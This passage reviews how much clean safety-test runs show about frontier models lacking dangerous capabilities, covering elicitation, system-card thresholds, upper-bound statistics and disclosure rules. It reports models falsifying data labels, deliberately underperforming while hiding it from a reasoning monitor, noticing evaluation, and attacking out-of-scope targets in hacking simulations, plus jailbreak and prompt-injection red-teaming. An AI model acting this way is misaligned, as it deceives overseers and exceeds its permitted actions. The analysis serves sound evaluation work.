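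This makes the second claim narrower and easier to test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines each cyber risk by an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In one example, a model lets a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The template starts with the easiest harmful scenarios, on the assumption that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

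Barnett and Thiergart reply that no principled method can show whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. Further training or a new scaffold might turn failure into success, as with GPT-4 Turbo. A model that has some of the skills for a task might also learn the rest from material in its prompt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise accepts that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance and that it is unclear how much elicitation is enough.

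For misuse, however, Barnett and Thiergart accept that only the capabilities people can elicit matter. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and the ability to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights, and testers may not match a government's resources. The claim is therefore much easier to support for amateurs than for states.

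Wallace and colleagues came close to meeting these conditions. They played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and trained the model with OpenAI's own methods. The resulting model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The transcripts suggested that it failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. An explanation like this is useful evidence in itself, because it gives a reason to expect that attempts nobody made would also have failed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded the model had not reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

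The remaining doubts are about elicitation rather than sample size. Wallace and colleagues cite small training sets, simple scaffolds and a lack of examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but risky for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Whether the model has a capability could therefore depend on what the attacker is trying to do.

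For some risks, most of the support for the claim has to come from evidence other than test results. Kaur concludes this about very rare failures. Barnett and Thiergart conclude it about AI systems that might act against their developers' wishes, since such a system might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out. Fine-tuning is less reassuring here because people can't write training examples of skills they don't have. Accordingly, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on the model's reasoning traces and OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation as well as on test results.

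Nobody has worked out how much other kinds of evidence should count. Kaur calculates the ceiling only for test results and leaves studies of a model's internal workings, trials with human users and expert judgement for later work. A developer's statements about its own elicitation are also hard for outsiders to check. If a clean run can cut the odds only fivefold, adding evidence of unknown strength may help, but it doesn't justify a precise figure for the remaining risk.

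Some of the alternatives can justify a release without showing that the capability is absent. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety arguments to rely on a model's inability to cause serious harm. Once models cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers will have to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model reliably behaves well.

A well-supported claim that a model lacks a capability can become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more attackers can afford the long runs in which AISI found extra capabilities, and someone may invent a better scaffold for a model that is already in use. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and revise the argument when they appear. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can then restrict or withdraw it. A model that people have downloaded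 can't be recalled, so the tests before its release have to allow for elicitation methods that don't exist yet.

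## What developers report when they say a capability is ruled out

Developers usually define a threshold for a dangerous capability, test the model and judge whether it has crossed that threshold. They seldom say that the model lacks the capability altogether. Two examples from September 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. The companies rely mainly on expert judgement and test scores when they conclude that a model falls short of a threshold. They report some clean results without the number of attempts, which the miss formula needs.

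### How developers word the claim

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, so it assumes that Mythos 5.1 has and applies the matching safeguards. It concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model has not reached CB-2, because of weaknesses in the model's work, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the previous model's extra restrictions on biology research.

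OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". By September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and it concludes that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical" there.

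A developer that can't rule out a capability treats it as present. It adds safeguards but may still release the model. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored its use of tools inside the company and paused any work that didn't comply. It then released the model with further protections. Such safeguards give a developer less reason to settle whether the model has the capability, and Anthropic says it may spend less time on that question when the relevant protections are already in place.

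OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. Anthropic takes advice from outside evaluators but also makes the final decision itself.

### Expert ratings and test scores

For CB-2, Anthropic asked experts to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could give. No expert gave a 4, and the biology experts' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

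If each of those three chemists counts as one attempt and a rating of 4 as a hit, the clean run gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the hit rate. The count is therefore weak evidence, and most of the ratings' value comes from the experts' explanations of what the model did badly.

Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using AI models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell these two teams from the other three, and the best team without a plant specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the model largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario, although specialists kept a modest edge. Five teams are too few to show how often this would happen. In an outside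 review of the public evidence on CB-2, MCNAIR also notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

OpenAI based its conclusion about Critical biology on four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. The miss formula doesn't apply to these tests because each result is a score, not a count of hits.

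OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a "lower bound" on what the model can do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might reveal more capability. It has some evidence that removing refusals wouldn't be enough for the model to reach the thresholds. On the three new tests, a version without the usual refusals scored about the same as the normal version and also missed every threshold.

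Refusals can keep a model's score below a threshold. One of OpenAI's tests for the High level has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

A model could also do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, but nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but it doesn't show that Astra did so in the capability tests.

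A model can also have some successes and still fall below a threshold. In one automated biology test, Anthropic required a model to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens to reach even "low concern". Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect what would work in a laboratory.

### Four results with counts

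OpenAI published several results with enough detail to calculate a bound. Two come from tests of how the model behaves, one from a simulation of ordinary use, and one from a test of hacking ability. The bounds in the table use the exact Clopper–Pearson method and assume independent attempts.

| Tester | One attempt | Hits | 95% upper bound | Unsupported assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | One run of a simulated research task | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% | One task represents other situations |
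| OpenAI | One replayed coding task | 0 of 54,218 | 0.0055% | The monitor would recognise a real hit |
| AISI | One simulated cyber challenge | 2 of 500 | 1.3% | The model would act the same way outside a simulation |
| Irregular | One very hard hacking challenge | 0 of 7 | 35% | The test brought out the model's full ability |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked Astra to label data for research on AI welfare. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm of inaccurate data, and Astra did not falsify labels in any of them. At the original rate, it would have done so in about 34, so the explanation almost certainly changed its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 ordinary runs, which shows that the test can detect the behaviour.

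But all 20,000 runs used the same simulated task, so they can't support a bound of 0.015% on dishonesty in general. Across Apollo's tests, in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had three days for the whole evaluation and doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

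For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra write the final turn of each. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action was part of a broader harmful plan. It rated 34 tasks at 3 or above and none at 4. The bound of about one in 18,100 assumes that the monitor catches every real case of a 4. According to OpenAI, only false alarms and artificial examples have triggered that rating, so nobody has measured how often the monitor catches real cases. If it catches half, the bound doubles to about one in 9,000.

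The bound also applies only to tasks like these. GPT-5.6 Sol had no ratings of 4 either, but in a separate test with extremely hard hacking problems, it attacked a decoy system outside its assignment in 55% of runs at maximum effort. Those attacks might not have been rated 4, but they show that a model can behave much worse on tasks that are rare in ordinary work.

AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with what looked like accidental internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Those two runs disprove a claim that the model never does this in the simulation. The upper bound of 1.3% applies only to the more explicit instructions, since the observed rate without them was 12%.

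Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that the environment is simulated, its attack rate would be lower in real systems than in the test. AISI warns against relying on this, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much this matters.

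Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but none of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Even if those seven were a random sample from a larger set of such challenges, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of the larger set.

OpenAI's own experts got a different result with a longer test. They let Astra work on a widely used browser with help from up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it broke into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. Irregular may have used harder targets, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But anyone who had seen only Irregular's clean result could easily have concluded that the model couldn't break into hardened software.

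### Clean results without a count

OpenAI reports other clean results in the same document without giving the number of attempts. Astra never attacked the decoy that GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked, though OpenAI warns that this zero is limited evidence about other tasks. A table of workplace tests also lists rates of 0.0% for some kinds of harm, such as destructive actions. The upper bound would be 5.8% after 50 clean runs and 0.06% after 5,000.

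Four private red-teaming companies looked for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made or how long they spent. If each company's work counts as one campaign, four clean campaigns give a bound of 53%. The companies had long experience with OpenAI's models and unusual access, including information about which safeguard had blocked an attempt, so their campaigns may be much stronger evidence than the bound alone. OpenAI could show this by publishing how often the same companies succeed against a model with a known weakness.

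OpenAI reports that part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. This figure can't replace k, the number of attempts, because the same computing time could cover millions of short prompts or far fewer long campaigns. The search also found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed, so only attempts made after those changes can count towards a bound on the final system's failure rate.

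Some of the reporting accounts for repeated attempts. The company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated what a clean run on each of eight widely used test suites would show. Kaur calls the miss probability the "false-certification probability". The table covers five of the suites, and the other three have between 299 and 2,100 items.

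| Suite | Items | Miss probability at a harm rate of 1% | Miss probability at 0.1% | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.01% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

At a harm rate of 1%, every suite except XSTest has a miss probability below 5%, but at 0.1% none of them do. Kaur therefore considers the suites large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

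The suites in the table measure different things, so the table doesn't rank them. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, so a clean run wouldn't show how often the model gives harmful answers. SafetyBench has the best figures because it is the largest, but its questions are multiple-choice, so it could easily miss a model that picks the safe option but helps when someone asks for harmful instructions. Its Chinese subset also leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords.

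Kaur takes only the number of items from each suite. The harm rates are assumptions, and clustered prompts would raise the true miss probabilities.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. If a new model cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. With 2,100 prompts the chance is 59%, and to reach 80%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% and still be unable to show that it is safer than the previous model.

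Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Most users aren't attackers, so a test of attacks should look different from ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

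### Nine disclosures and a reporting template

In a preliminary review of nine reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. The Claude 2 result, four flagged prompts out of 328, fits this description. None of the nine reports gave the information about clustering needed to interpret such a count.

The reports date from 2023 to May 2025, so they don't describe current practice. OpenAI's card for Astra gives exact counts for several results, including all four in the table above. But it includes no measure of how similar the attempts were for those four results, and some of the clean results have no count.

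Other reviews have found similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. It finds that practices vary considerably and that many reports give only basic information about elicitation. Readers may then be unable to tell whether a low score is close to the model's true ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that reporting on outside assessments is also inconsistent, and that system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods.

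Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm before using a clean run in a safety argument. The main fields are:

- the procedure, the unit of one attempt, the number of attempts and the number of hits
- the number of responses to each prompt and how strongly their results are correlated
- the exact upper bound, and a second bound that allows for clustering
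- how often the procedure gets a hit on a model with the capability and on an acceptable one
- how the test prompts differ from real use, and how the model handles unfamiliar attacks
- the strongest claim that the test supports

Kaur wants developers to report the limit that a clean run supports instead of saying that they saw no harmful outputs. A clean run on AdvBench, for example, shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 174, so it can't rule out a harm that might occur once in 10,000 attempts. When a harm may be too rare for any practical test to find, Kaur wants developers to name the other evidence they rely on.

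Kaur says that developers already have all the data the template needs. This is true of the counts, which would take almost no effort to publish. The claim is less convincing for the hit rate on an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate, and for the comparison with real attacks, given the lack of public data. A shorter template with the unit, the two counts, the number of distinct prompts and the result of a positive control would be easier to require and would fix most of the problems in the four worked examples.

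Kaur also wants developers to publish their harm categories and decision criteria before they see the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that they also register in advance which results would signal a substantial increase in risk. Committing in advance would make it harder to choose a threshold that the model happens to miss. It would be especially useful for new tests like OpenAI's, where the developer sets the threshold and has no earlier results from other companies to compare with.

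### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), the framework must describe how they assess and reduce risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't directly require outside evaluation. The law also doesn't specify how many attempts developers must make to elicit a capability or how hard they must try.

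Anthropic uses a single framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, outside evaluators test different versions of a model, which can include versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests.

Levy and Perl found that neither the EU AI Act nor the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, defines acceptable risk as a number or provides a technical method for checking that a system's risk is acceptable. Without a number, a regulator can't say how many clean attempts are enough.

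Aviation does have such numbers. Levy and Perl give the example of flight controls, which may fail no more than once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can confirm a rate that low just by running the software. Aviation standards therefore also require developers to document and trace each stage of their work. A regulator that set an equally strict limit for catastrophic misuse of AI would also have to decide what evidence to accept besides clean tests.

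AISI, an official body that contributed to the Astra card, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It didn't test whether the model evades monitors, so it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It also notes that it had limited time and that its behaviour tests covered only a small range of possible problems.

Even an exact count is hard for outsiders to check if the developer ran the test itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says that without access to a company's internal models and systems, it can be hard to confirm more than the company chooses to disclose. Outside testers such as AISI, Apollo and Irregular can reduce this problem if they have enough time and access and can publish their own counts.
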